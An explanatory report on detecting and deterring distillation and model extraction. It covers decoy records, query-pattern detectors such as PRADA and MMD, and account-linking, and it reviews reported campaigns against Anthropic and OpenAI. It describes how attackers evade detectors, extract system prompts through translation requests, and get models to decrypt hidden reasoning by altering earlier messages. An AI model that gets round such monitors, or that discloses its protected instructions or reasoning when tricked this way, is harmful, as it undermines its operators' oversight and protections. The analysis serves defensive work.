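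False records can harm users. Staff can exclude fakes from a database's reports, but a model may blend what it learned from a decoy into an answer, and the user cannot tell. For example, someone might call a fake clinic's telephone number in an emergency. Operators can limit the risk by inventing only private individuals, avoiding medical, legal and financial facts, and using addresses they control. A few hundred fake people are unlikely to affect a model's general ability, but each extra copy of their records makes it more likely that one of them will appear in an answer to a legitimate user.

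### Retrieval stores and system prompts

Many companies connect a model to a collection of documents called a retrieval store. Software searches the store for passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. A thief who asks enough questions can copy the collection piece by piece, even though the model never trained on it.

Honey records should work better in a retrieval store than in training data, because the model doesn't have to memorise them. Much as in a database, one copy is enough and the operator can replace it at any time. The alarm can go off when the search software picks the document, before the model has written anything.

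The difficulty with decoy documents is that legitimate users can also retrieve them, which causes false alarms. Suppose a store has 10,000 documents, including 20 decoys. A thief who copies 1,000 documents at random has about an 86% chance of copying at least one decoy. But an employee whose questions retrieve 50 different documents in a month has about a 10% chance of retrieving one, so 500 such employees would set off about 48 false alarms a month.

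Retrieval selects records that match the question, so a decoy about a nonexistent supplier will rarely come up in honest use, but someone working through the whole collection may well reach it. The operator has to place decoys where a systematic thief would look but employees would not. This is easier in a store of customer files, where each employee has a few clients, than in a small handbook that everyone searches. Broad questions remain a problem because a fake customer could end up in a total or a mailing list.

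A company can also put decoys in its system prompt, the instructions that it places before each conversation and usually wants to keep private. If a random string from the prompt appears in an answer, the model has disclosed at least part of its instructions. This check is exact and takes little computation, but it detects disclosure of the instructions, not of training data or weights. Curious users also ask chatbots about their instructions, so a single match is weak evidence of malice.

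An attacker can avoid the match by asking for a translation or summary of the instructions, which may leave the string out. A fake password for a service the operator controls covers some of these cases, because an attacker who tries it raises an alarm however the model revealed it. If the operator puts a different password in each business customer's system prompt, a login attempt also shows which prompt leaked. But the model also reads the fake password, and may set off the alarm itself if the instructions seem to tell it to use the service.

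## Finding extraction in the pattern of queries

To detect distillation as it happens, an operator has to look at what customers ask, because canaries and honey records are not designed for that. Researchers first looked for patterns within one customer's queries and later in whole batches of traffic.

### Distances between one customer's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described one of the first general detectors of model extraction in *PRADA* (2018). It protects image classifiers, which assign pictures labels such as "stop sign". It was designed for attackers who have only a few real pictures and make more by altering them, in steps chosen to learn as much as possible from each of the classifier's answers.

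For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier picture from the same customer that received the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score W between 0 and 1 for how closely the remaining distances follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ. Innocent customers' distances tend to form a bell curve, much as distances between random points in a box do. An attacker's altered pictures lie at a few fixed distances from the originals, which produces spikes in the distribution.

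On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA with δ = 0.96 caught all three attacks the researchers tried, two of them within 130 queries, and raised no false alarms. On a model that recognizes traffic signs, δ = 0.87 also raised no false alarms but missed one attack out of four. Raising δ to 0.94 caught all four but set off many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car, which sends 30 pictures of the same sign as it approaches. Those pictures are close to each other and far from pictures of the next sign, so their distances, like those of an attacker's queries, don't form a bell curve.

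An attacker who knows the method can evade PRADA by adding useless queries that fill in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one. Splitting the queries among enough accounts also works, because PRADA checks each customer's queries separately.

An attacker with plenty of real images doesn't need to alter any of them. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran PRADA on an attack that used ordinary photographs from a different dataset, and the distances between queries looked almost the same as a legitimate customer's. Someone distilling a language model usually doesn't need to alter queries either, since text is easy to find or generate.

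### Similar pairs and unfamiliar inputs

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, looks for accounts that send many pairs of similar queries. It uses an encoder, a model that turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar inputs get nearby embeddings. SEAT's designers trained the encoder on deliberately altered examples, a method called adversarial training, so that small changes do not fool it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that in the original tests SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts across 13 sets of images, and that attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

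*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists both PRADA and SEAT as unable to catch copiers who use ready-made images. Its detector measures how far each query lies from typical training examples in the protected model's internal representation. They report that it can raise an alarm after 50 queries. It also identified colluding accounts with over 91% accuracy, because queries chosen by the same method deviate from the training data in similar ways. D-ADD makes a related comparison over a sliding window of each account's recent queries, adjusting for gradual changes in innocent use. It sends random labels to accounts that look suspicious.

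Both methods work only if innocent customers' inputs resemble the training data more than a copier's do. That is plausible for a model that only reads traffic signs, but a general chatbot has trained on much of the public web, so a copier's maths problems resemble its training data as closely as a student's homework does. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) adds that an attacker with many accounts can evade detectors such as PRADA and D-ADD by making each account look harmless.

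### Comparing a traffic window with past traffic

The detector of Liu and colleagues, published in June 2026, avoids both problems to some extent. It compares new queries with past innocent queries instead of the training data, and the traffic window it judges can contain queries from one account or many. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns every query into an embedding. The encoder is a small public model and needs no training on attacks.
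2. The detector compares the window with a batch of past innocent queries of the same size, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
3. It repeats the comparison with 20 randomly chosen batches and averages the results to get the window's score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. To set this, the operator compares 1,000 random pairs of innocent batches with each other and takes the 95th percentile of the results.

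MMD starts from a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a window X of m queries and a past batch Y of n queries, the detector computes

MMD²(X, Y) = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a query with itself. The first term is the average similarity between queries in the window, the second is the average within the past batch, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If both batches have the same mix of queries, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the window contains a cluster of its own, its queries resemble each other more than they resemble past traffic, and the result is positive.

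As a simplified example, suppose k is 1 for two queries on the same topic and 0 otherwise. MMD² then equals, on average, the sum of the squared differences between each topic's share of past traffic and its share of the new window. If past traffic is 50% programming, 30% writing and 20% medicine, and the new window is all medicine, the result is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.98. The real detector has no list of topics and can also detect differences in style and format.

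### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of query sets, one from a published extraction method and one of normal queries. They put 80% of the normal queries in a reference pool and kept the rest for testing. For each pair, they drew random windows of 1,500 queries, some with only normal queries, some with only attack queries and some with both, and repeated the test with three random seeds. They also adapted older detectors to the same embeddings and windows. One of these, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic.

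| Detector | Innocent windows flagged | 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | 25% attack queries | All attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD did, but its false alarms would make it much less useful. If one window in 100 contained such an attack, about 5% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 67% of MMD's.

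The older detectors did even worse in their original form. PRADA raised an alarm on 51.6% of innocent customers' query streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so its alarms were no help in telling the two apart. SEAT flagged 14.3% of innocent accounts and 15.0% of attackers. One reason is that extraction text can be more or less repetitive than normal text. The adapted SEAT's average detection rate rose from 34% to 78% when the researchers let it flag unusually low similarity as well as unusually high similarity.

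A 95th-percentile threshold would normally give about 5% false positives. The averaging in step 3 probably explains why the rate was only 0.3%. The threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more than an average of 20, so an innocent window's average score rarely reaches it. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison per window, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

Detection rates varied widely between pairs. When 5% of queries were attacks, MMD caught every window in one pair that mixed attack text from an encyclopedia with film reviews, and 53% of windows in another such pair. When the same kind of attack text was mixed with reading-comprehension questions, it caught only 4% of windows in two of the pairs. MMD responds to differences in subject and style, and the differences between encyclopedia articles and film reviews are unrelated to theft.

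Most of the normal queries came from datasets for tasks such as sorting news articles or judging whether a review is positive. Only one pair used real chatbot conversations, which were medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On this pair, MMD raised no false alarms and caught every window in which 10% of the queries were attacks. It caught 47% of windows when 5% were attacks, but this result varied widely across the three seeds. The results on this pair are probably the most relevant to a chatbot company, but they cover only one subject and one extraction method.

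### Why small shares and small windows are hard

If a fraction ρ of the queries in a window come from an attacker and the rest follow the usual mix, the window's mix differs from normal by ρ times the difference between attack and normal queries. MMD² squares this difference, so the signal is proportional to ρ². A window with 10% attack queries has 1% of the signal of a pure attack window, and one with 5% has 0.25%.

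The random variation between innocent windows shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the window, so the signal-to-noise ratio depends on ρ²n. Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five of the pairs, and the results fit this pattern.

| Queries in window | Attack share | ρ²n | Windows caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
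| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

With windows of 100 queries, the detector misses nearly all diluted attacks but catches almost every window in which at least half the queries come from the attacker. So 100 queries may be enough to detect a careless copier who uses one account. Detection is harder when copiers mix their queries with harmless ones or spread them over accounts that each send very few.

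Each time the attack's share of queries halves, the operator needs a window four times as large to get the same signal. To match the result for an attack that made up 10% of 1,500 queries, the operator would need 150,000 queries if the attack's share were 1%, and 15 million if it were 0.1%. A large service has that much traffic, but the calculation assumes that innocent traffic varies only by chance. Real customers' interests also change from week to week, and that variation doesn't disappear in a larger window. Beyond some size, a bigger window would mostly make the detector more sensitive to harmless changes.

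A lower threshold also helps detect diluted attacks. Using the 90th percentile instead of the 95th raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% on the same five pairs, but false positives rose from none to 1.6%.

### When the past traffic already contains an attack

The method relies on a pool of benign traffic. An extractor may have been active when the operator collected it, so Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the pool and set the threshold again.

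| Attack share of reference pool | Innocent windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The same reasoning about mixtures explains these figures. If the attack's share is ρ in the window and c in the pool, the signal is proportional to (ρ − c)². The detector flagged about 60% of windows when the two shares differed by five percentage points, at least 90% when they differed by ten, and almost none when they were equal. Because it detects differences between the window and the pool, it can also flag a window with no attack queries if the pool contains some.

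Contamination of 5% would be extraordinary across all of a large company's traffic, but it is more plausible in a narrow pool, such as queries about one branch of medicine. Even 1% contamination halved the detection of the most diluted attacks, though windows containing only attack queries set off the alarm at every contamination level. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with traffic the operator has good reason to trust and controlling what enters the pool later. This would help, but as the pool ages, it gradually stops resembling what honest customers ask.

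### A copier who tries to avoid the detector

Liu and colleagues also ran a small test with attackers who chose their queries to keep MMD low. The target model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One attacker penalized queries that raised the MMD score, and the other chose queries closest to normal traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70% for the first attacker and 78% for the second. When they made up 10% or more, the detector still caught every window.

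The evasion made the copies less accurate. A student trained on the original queries was right 76.4% of the time, while the two evasive attackers' students were right about 67% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so evasion reduced the students' advantage over guessing by roughly a third.

This is encouraging for defenders, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. The queries that were useful for copying this small classifier happened to stand out. Someone trying to copy a chatbot's everyday programming ability could find useful questions among those customers already ask. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attackers might search larger pools of queries or paraphrase them.

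### The same detector on real weeks of traffic

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested MMD under more realistic conditions. The test used about a million WildChat messages from April 2023 to April 2024 in their original order and treated each IP address as an account. Khilar replaced 50 innocent accounts with colluding ones that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, though none of them sent more than a typical user. The colluders took their queries from public model-training datasets.

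Khilar used the eight weeks before the test period to set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Over the 24 test weeks, MMD flagged 11.6% of innocent windows. It caught 60% of campaigns that sent maths problems, 32% of those that sent programming tasks, and 1% of those that sent queries from Alpaca, a set of instructions on many subjects.

The false positive rate was therefore almost 40 times the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues found, although Khilar was aiming for a stricter threshold. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies built innocent windows. Liu and colleagues drew queries at random from a pool, which gives every innocent window nearly the same mix. In a real week, many similar queries may arrive together because a class has homework due or a company runs a script. One innocent customer's project that makes up 6% of a window and was absent from past traffic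 gives a stronger signal than a similar attack that makes up 5%.

Innocent use also changes over time. Thresholds that Khilar set on early weeks and left unchanged flagged 12% of later innocent weeks instead of the intended 1%. The thresholds therefore need updating, but each update could add attack traffic to the data used to set them.

MMD's signal was more reliable than its threshold. When Khilar chose the threshold with hindsight to give exactly 1% false alarms, MMD still caught 58% of the maths campaigns. A company can't choose thresholds with hindsight, but with years of stable traffic it might get closer to that result than a test on a few months of public data.

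Counting windows makes this kind of evidence look stronger than it is. Khilar points out that 960 innocent windows without a false alarm, all from the same 24 weeks, show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 12%. Windows from one week share news, deadlines and unusual customers, so the 24 weeks are the independent cases. Liu and colleagues' result of about six false alarms in 2,100 innocent windows is also less precise than it looks, because the windows came from a handful of text collections.

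WildChat is also limited because it records people using a free chat service. Distillers often use an API, where far more of the innocent traffic comes from scripts, so real API traffic could be harder to monitor than either study suggests. Other recent work does little to address this. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates defences against distillation but leaves query detection to future work.

### Looking for accounts that move together

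Khilar also built a detector for groups of accounts. It summarises the topics each account asks about in a week and measures how they depart from the previous four weeks' traffic, so that asking about a popular subject doesn't count as unusual. It then looks for accounts that depart in the same direction, scores the group that does so most strongly, and compares that score with those of the most coordinated groups in past weeks.

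An early version gave more weight to accounts that departed further from normal, so one person who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the result. A later version compares only the direction of each account's departure, not its size. Fifty accounts that all favour the same kind of maths problem then stand out, even if each favours it only slightly.

Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data that had not been used to develop it. The later version caught every campaign that sent maths problems from a dataset, with false alarms in 1.9% of innocent windows, above the intended 1%. In the earlier weeks, detectors that judged one account at a time had caught at most 1% of campaigns of this kind. Comparing accounts with each other clearly helps detect campaigns that are spread thinly.

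An alarm from the early version was also a good place to start an investigation. Between 94% and 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all colluders. An operator who banned only the flagged accounts would leave most of the campaign running.

Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window of these tests, a much larger share than they would at a large company, where 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. When colluders were 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that caught most campaigns while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. The colluders' signal was often still present, but the detector picked an innocent group that stood out more.

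The method may be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts in advance, searching for accounts that behaved like them recovered 96% to 100% of all the colluders. These figures are optimistic because Khilar chose the thresholds with hindsight and assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size. The initial accounts could come from signals such as linked internet addresses. Companies already rely heavily on such signals, according to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026).

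### Customers who look like extractors

The false alarms that are hardest to eliminate come from honest customers who send queries in bulk. Khilar simulated customers testing the model on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, from three or ten accounts. The early version of the group detector flagged them in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation. In the final test, the later version flagged the ten-account evaluations every time and the three-account ones 34% of the time. The early version rarely flagged evaluations covering many subjects, but it also rarely flagged distillation with a broad dataset.

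Khilar designed the detector to recognise machine-generated training questions, but it caught 94% of campaigns that used human-written questions and only 79% of those that used generated ones. It detects groups of accounts that concentrate on a subject ordinary users seldom ask about, whatever their reason.

Data-labelling firms are even harder to tell apart from extractors. Such a firm might send 50,000 customer reviews and ask the model to classify each one and explain its choice. Someone copying the model's ability to classify reviews would do the same.

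A modest number of these customers can greatly reduce the precision of an otherwise good detector. In the earlier example, a company had 1,000,000 accounts and 200 extractors, and its detector caught 90% of extractors and wrongly flagged 0.01% of ordinary accounts, which gave a precision of 64%. If 2,000 of the accounts belong to evaluators and labelling firms, and the detector flags 90% of those too, it raises 180 true alarms, about 100 false alarms on ordinary accounts and 1,800 on evaluators and labelling firms. Precision falls to 9%. Tightening the threshold wouldn't help much, because these customers score as high as the extractors.

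The company could keep a list of bulk customers it has checked and exclude them from the alarms. If the list covered 95% of them, 90 would still set off the alarm, and precision would recover to about 49%. The list would need regular review, since an extractor who got onto it would not set off the alarm. New bulk customers would also set off false alarms until someone had checked them.

Comparing an account with its own past behaviour would clear the insurer that sends the same template every month. It works less well for evaluators, who may send nothing for weeks and then run thousands of questions when a new model comes out. Volume can help a little, because an evaluator usually needs answers to a fixed set of questions, while a distiller benefits from collecting more. An account that keeps asking new questions of the same kind therefore deserves a closer look, although a labelling firm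 with a steady supply of reviews would do that too.

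## How developers detect distillation campaigns

Besides the content of requests, an operator can see who pays for an account, where its requests come from and when they arrive. In the campaigns that Anthropic has described in most detail, this information helped distinguish accounts copying its models from honest bulk customers.

### Anthropic's three cases

In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude.

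| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, identical patterns, metadata pointing to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
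| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

The average account sent about 670 exchanges. Liu and colleagues' window-based detector mostly judged 1,500 queries at a time, so the average account would never fill a window if the detector looked at each account separately. Together, the accounts sent enough to fill more than 10,000 windows, so the operator had plenty of evidence if it could tell which accounts belonged together.

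The average number of exchanges per account differed greatly between the campaigns. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which works out at 3,400 or more exchanges per account, or at least two full windows. That leaves an average of roughly 570 per account for DeepSeek and MiniMax. Judging each account separately might therefore have exposed Moonshot's accounts, but probably not most of the others. Moonshot used several types of account and reached Claude by different routes, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognise the accounts as one operation.

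### Linking the accounts

The simplest link between accounts is a shared payment method. An operator can treat each account as a point, draw a line between any two that have paid with the same card or used the same internet address, and look for groups of connected points. The operator can then pool each group's queries and judge them as if they came from one customer.

Timing can link accounts that use different payment cards. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek used load balancing, in which a program splits a queue of tasks among many accounts to finish faster and attract less attention. Such accounts tend to start and stop together. If two accounts were each active in 17 random hours of a 168-hour week, they would overlap in fewer than two hours on average, so an overlap of 15 would be very hard to explain by chance. But two unrelated firms in the same city may overlap for most of the working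 day, so the operator has to compare accounts with others that are active at similar times.

Operators can link accounts that use the same prompt template. Anthropic describes receiving variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. An operator could look for such templates by removing the parts of a prompt that vary and counting how many accounts send what remains. Some templates spread for innocent reasons, such as when thousands of people copy an example from the same online course.

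Signs that prove little alone can be strong together. Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how common the sign is among extractors / how common it is among innocent customers)

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000,000 accounts are extractors, so the odds that a given account is an extractor are about 1 to 5,000. If a certain template is 100 times as common among extractors as among innocent customers, and a card shared with other suspicious accounts is 50 times as common, the odds for an account with both rise to 1 to 1. Synchronised timing that is 10 times as common among extractors would raise them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

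Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent among innocent customers. A company might buy accounts for 300 employees on one card and have them all run the same program at nine every morning. It would show all three signs for one harmless reason, and an operator that multiplied the three ratios would be far too confident that it had found a distillation campaign.

Evidence of identity can distinguish that company from a copier. Anthropic says it used request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, to identify particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff, but it doesn't say which details matched. A reliable match with a competitor's employee would be much harder to explain innocently than a shared payment card. But such a match probably depends on the copier making a mistake. The published cases are ones that Anthropic managed to trace, so they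 are poor evidence of how many campaigns can be traced.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so a switch by one account is weak evidence of distillation. The evidence is stronger when hundreds of accounts that already seem linked switch at once.

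### Four prompts per user

In July 2026, attackers spread their queries much more thinly across OpenAI's service. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), activity started low on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts that fitted an extraction pattern from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

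The attackers wanted the model's hidden reasoning. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, then asked the model to decrypt it and write it out in plain text. OpenAI later fixed the bug that made this possible.

Four prompts are far too few to compare one user statistically with ordinary traffic. Pooling everyone's traffic would not help much. If a service handled a billion prompts a day, the attacker's 16,000 prompts over two days would be eight in every million, and the signal MMD measures shrinks with the square of that share.

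The request itself was odd, though, because few honest users would paste in encrypted reasoning from another conversation and ask the model to write out what it says. OpenAI hasn't published the pattern it searched for, but it may have resembled the signatures that network defenders use for known attacks more than a general test for unusual traffic. A signature can work on a single prompt, with few false alarms, but someone has to discover the attack first.

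That seems to have taken time here, though the public record does not show how much. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July. OpenAI writes only that the "earliest observed activity" was in the first week of July, and investigators could have found that activity later by searching old logs. OpenAI could therefore have noticed it immediately or up to nearly four weeks later.

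OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but is unsure whether all of it was related. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and told the outlet it was withholding further details for security reasons. Withholding them is reasonable if they would help future attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to verify the attribution.

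OpenAI has since described enforcement on a larger scale. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, totaling thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that bans rose markedly in the summer. The number of bans does not show what share of campaigns OpenAI catches, because it could rise if detection improved, if there were more campaigns, or if attackers divided the same work among more accounts.

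### Resellers and the government advisory

According to CyberScoop, security experts at Google and elsewhere say that Chinese companies obtain thousands of accounts through black or grey markets. Their description of how companies get access is similar to Anthropic's.

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, described these markets in a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Some requests allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", and others through aggregators, services that offer many companies' models and automatically obscure details about the user. If an operator blocked one route, software moved the traffic to another.

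The agencies recommend watching for three patterns of use:

- **Usage out of proportion to the subscription.** The advisory says that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. An account that ten people share will use much more than a typical subscriber's, but so will one honest programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight.
- **New accounts that immediately use their full allowance.** A replacement for a banned account can resume the old one's work at once. So can a business that has just moved its software from another provider.
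- **Traffic on the scale of a large company.** This is suspicious from an account that claims to belong to a student, and ordinary from an insurer.

All three depend on volume, so they would probably have missed users who sent four prompts each. But they work without reading the prompts, which matters for customers whose data the operator has promised not to keep.

The agencies also want AI companies and cloud providers to compare what they see. If a copier splits 45,000 queries evenly among three providers, each sees only a third of the evidence. In its February cases, Anthropic already relied partly on other companies that had seen the same actors. But when companies share suspicions, an innocent customer flagged by one could lose access to several services.

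### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

By October, Anthropic had combined detection with measures that make reasoning harder for anyone to extract. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a detailed account.

Anthropic concentrates on the model's reasoning because distillers want it most. It trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for those trained on summaries of it. OpenAI found a similar difference in tests of cybersecurity skills.

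Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains how attackers obtained Claude's full reasoning. Claude returns its reasoning to API customers in encrypted blocks, and their software sends the blocks back with each new message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. An attacker who changed the earlier part of the conversation could sometimes get Claude to decrypt a block and print it.

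The API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are the same as when Claude produced the block. If they aren't, it returns an error, or removes the block if the developer has chosen that option. On several models, only the account that produced a block, or an account linked to it, can use the block again. This also stops a distiller who loses an account from moving that account's unread blocks to a new account.

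These limits don't require Anthropic to guess which customers are distilling, which avoids the problem of two customers sending identical queries for different reasons. But honest developers also edit earlier messages, most often to shorten a long conversation. Some have had to change their software. Those who let the API drop the blocks instead may pay for many more output tokens, because Claude has to work without its earlier reasoning.

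Anthropic first applied the limits to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. Older accounts are still exempt from the limits on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which probably makes those accounts more valuable to resellers. The limits on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cover every account.

The second part of the defence is a classifier, a program that sorts requests into suspicious and acceptable ones. It works in two stages and blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside special tags. 许 reports a false positive rate below 0.1% but does not say what the rate counts, such as requests or users.

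The rate's unit makes a large difference. If the rate is per request, which seems most likely for a tool that blocks requests, a customer who sends thousands of requests could expect a few wrongful blocks. If it is per account over some period, at most one honest customer in 1,000 would be wrongly blocked in that period. The rate could also mean that fewer than 0.1% of blocked requests were innocent, which would be a claim about precision and far more impressive.

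If the false positive rate is per request and the classifier catches 90% of extraction attempts, its precision is about 90% when 1% of requests are attempts, but about 8% when only 0.01% are. Attempts may be fairly common. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, so they could account for a noticeable share of requests even if they are a tiny share of customers.

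The third part makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that persist face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Let c be the price of a request and s the share of attempts that succeed. Each success costs the attacker c if blocked requests are free and c/s if they are charged for, so an attacker who succeeds once in 100 attempts pays 100 times as much under the new policy. An honest customer would pay at most about 0.1% more on average for wrongly blocked requests, if the rate is per request and those requests are of ordinary size. Some customers would pay much more because their work resembles extraction.

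Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. These fastest cases don't show how long a typical account stayed active before it was banned.

### What a 90 to 99% fall can miss

Anthropic reports that distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens, which it describes as early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic can only count tokens that it knows went to distillers, so both the earlier and later counts omit any extraction it did not recognise.

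The table uses invented amounts to show how much that could matter. In the last column, some attackers have switched to a method that Anthropic does not recognise.

| | Before | After, unrecognised amount unchanged | After, some attackers switch methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised extraction | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Unrecognised extraction | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 25 | 65 |
| Reported fall | | 95% | 95% |
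| Actual fall | | 79% | 46% |

The reported figure could also be about right. The limits on reusing reasoning apply whether or not Anthropic has noticed an attacker, so they should also reduce unrecognised extraction that uses the same trick. The risk of error is greater for the classifier, because attacks that get past it may also be missing from the count of successful attacks.

Anthropic could estimate how many distillation campaigns it detects by hiring people to run secret ones, then measuring how many campaigns it noticed and how many tokens they obtained. It could also compare its detections with reports from other companies. If a partner named 50 distilling accounts and Anthropic's own tools had already flagged 40 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 80%. The true rate would probably be lower, because accounts that are easy for one company to find are often easy for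 another.

A fall in the number of stolen tokens also does not necessarily mean an equal fall in copied ability. In Anthropic's own test, student models trained on summaries still scored 71.8%. If such a model had scored 60% before training, the summaries would have given it more than half the improvement that the full reasoning did.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, but a real copier can continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. They found that some defences that had looked effective failed after this extra step.

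They also found that simple attacks using data that current APIs readily provide improved student models' reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. If so, Anthropic could prevent 99% of the extraction of exact reasoning, and copiers could still acquire much of the ability behind it. Detection based on batches of queries would remain useful because it does not depend on which kind of text the copier collects. Javaheri and colleagues also think that batch-level defences could be more effective.

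OpenAI's headline figure measures how often extraction attempts succeed, not how much was taken. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker needs an average of 500 attempts for one success against the newer model, up from about two. If 15,000 users sent four such prompts each, they would obtain about 120 pieces of reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 32,000 from GPT-6 Astra.

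Making each attempt less likely to succeed also helps detection, because an attacker has to try many more times and each try is another chance to be detected. This benefit disappears if someone finds a new method that works half the time. The test used attacks that OpenAI had thought of, which six AI attackers carried out according to 新智元, so the 0.2% figure does not apply to methods OpenAI had not considered.

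### Banning, blocking and charging

Banning an account that triggers an alarm may not achieve much by itself, because Anthropic says that resellers replace each banned account with a new one. Banning a whole network forces them to replace all its accounts at once, and can remove accounts that have not yet done anything suspicious.

Banning linked accounts can also remove innocent people. Some of the unrelated customers whose requests went through the network of 20,000 accounts may only have wanted help with an essay. But they were using Claude through a channel that Anthropic does not permit, so banning them is easier to defend than banning a business that happened to share an internet address with a distiller, and much easier to defend than banning the 300 employees on one company card.

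When an alarm is wrong, blocking a single request does less harm than a ban, and charging for the request adds a small cost. Both can be worthwhile at a precision too low to justify a ban. A customer who gets an error can also complain, and the operator can investigate and learn something about its false positive rate.

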